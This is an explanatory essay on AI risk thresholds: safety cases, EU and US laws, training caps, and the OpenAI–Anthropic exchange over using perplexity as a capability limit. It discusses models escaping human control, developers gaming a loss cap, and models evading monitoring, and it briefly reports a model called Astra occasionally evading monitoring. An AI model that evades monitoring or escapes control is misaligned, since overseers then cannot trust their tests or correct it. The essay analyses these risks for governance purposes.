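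Stelling and colleagues explain that a safety case can rest on several kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument requires much the same tests as a capability threshold. The other two become important as models improve, and they require different evidence. Testers must try to break the safeguards to support the second, and the third requires some way to tell what the model would do when nobody is watching.

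Safety cases are flexible because nobody has to specify every test in advance. That also makes them hard to judge, and a persuasive writer may get a weak case past a tired reviewer. They are also expensive, so Google requires one only when a model reaches a CCL. The threshold then only has to mark when a developer must make the full argument, which is easier than separating safe models from dangerous ones.

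### Lines in law

Lawmakers have mostly used sharp lines to decide which developers have duties, and have left developers to define dangerous capabilities. As Toh and Jain note, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The model's developer can show compliance by signing the EU Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The framework must include risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached.

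California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and covers models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both apply in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. RAISE gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while SB 53 normally gives them 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage, but the final law is closer to California's.

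OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both the EU Code and SB 53. It sets three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. A model in the lowest weapons tier gives little advantage over public information, or a minor advantage to experts. OpenAI hasn't set tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is often easier to address by monitoring use than by testing models before release.

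In this document, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Yet the document's upper two tiers for weapons and cyberattacks repeat the Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived those capability levels from an amount of harm, cutting that amount at least twentyfold should have lowered them. OpenAI may use the figures only to choose which kinds of risk to consider, and account for the smaller harms when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even so, the capability levels don't depend closely on either figure.

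Legal penalties can improve compliance but also encourage developers to write vaguer thresholds. Under SB 53, a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Prosecutors can check compliance with a precise threshold much more easily than with a promise to act "as appropriate". Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting a minimum level of precision.

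### Limits on training

Most capability thresholds trigger safeguards. A cap on training goes further by stopping developers from building a more capable model, at least for a time. The right place for a cap depends on whether danger increases suddenly or gradually.

Suppose a model scoring 120 or more on some capability scale could permanently escape human control, and a model scoring below 120 could not. The cap should then be far enough below 120 to allow for errors in testing and for the gain that one training run might bring. The benefits of a model at 125 would not justify raising the cap. Developers could raise it only if they learned that the danger point was higher, or found a way to keep control beyond it.

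If danger rises gradually, setting the cap means weighing each generation's added benefit against its added harm. Suppose each generation of models adds 10 units of benefit, while total expected harm without safeguards grows by half each generation and reaches 27 units in the fifth. The fifth generation then adds 9 units of harm, so it is worth building, but the sixth would add 13.5, so it is not. A safeguard that removes 80 per cent of the harm would keep the added harm below 10 units through the ninth generation. Leaving aside the safeguard's own cost, the cap should then move from the fifth generation to the ninth.

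These two cases become harder to tell apart when nobody knows where a sharp danger point is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 150, each extra point of capability in that range adds 2 percentage points to the chance of having crossed it. Expected harm then rises steadily, even though the actual danger jumps at a single point, and developers again have to weigh each step against its benefits. Research that narrows the range is especially valuable here. If developers learned that the danger point was between 130 and 150, they could safely advance to 130. If crossing it is irreversible, they have a strong reason to do that research before taking the next step.

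Governments have mostly used computing power for lines of this kind, because developers can count it before training starts. The EU's line of $10^{25}$ operations triggers duties, not a ban, and an American executive order required reporting at $10^{26}$ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Toh and Jain call computing power a coarse measure of capability and think it should set only a floor for how strictly to treat a model. A fixed line also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need only $10^{25}$ in just over two years, and a line set between those figures would no longer cover it.

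Anthropic has adopted a limit that requires much less measurement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Anyone inside the company can easily check whether a waiting period has been observed, but a short one has a small effect. If each model normally takes 120 days and needs the previous model's help, 14 extra days lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent.

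### The exchange over perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure that might track capability better than computing power does. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. (Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives probability $p_t$ to the correct token at each of $T$ positions, its log-perplexity is

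$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t.$$

This is the cross-entropy loss discussed in the dispute over emergent abilities, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The table gives OpenAI's figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). For each loss $\ell$, it also gives the typical probability, $e^{-\ell}$, that the model assigns to the correct token.

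| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

OpenAI is in effect predicting that models will gain important new abilities within a particular range on a smooth scale. If that prediction were reliable, developers could cap models just short of that range until they had better safeguards. But OpenAI matched the earlier figures to abilities after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

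On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their reasons, given in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, were to keep people in control and preserve individual freedom. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They supported using perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

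Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not capture reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

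Cyber tests support Kaplan's point. According to thezvi, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity. Yet GPT-5.5 solved most of AISI's expert puzzles, while no model could solve any when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. A cap that treated these two models alike would have missed one of the largest measured rises in dangerous ability.

Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily evade the limit by training a model in a way that worsened its loss without making it less capable. Even honest developers would struggle to compare their figures, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the negative logarithms of a model's probabilities for a passage add up to 900. If the passage has 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If another system divides the same passage into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the log-perplexity is 1.00. That difference is larger than the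 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but developers would still need a shared set of texts that none of them had used in training.

A cap on pretraining could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the delay to find better training methods, then advance faster once the cap rose.

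These objections count against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had already proposed combining loss with other measurements. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi thought perplexity was a much better guide than computing power, partly because more efficient algorithms account for much of the recent acceleration. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

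OpenAI and Anthropic agree most closely on monitoring. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Kaplan wants developers to track whether models can evade monitoring. A line is better justified here than at most levels of capability, because a developer can't trust the tests for any other threshold if a model can hide what it is doing. But models may gain this ability gradually too, as Astra's occasional success at evading monitoring suggests. Developers would still have to decide how often a model may evade monitoring before they stop.
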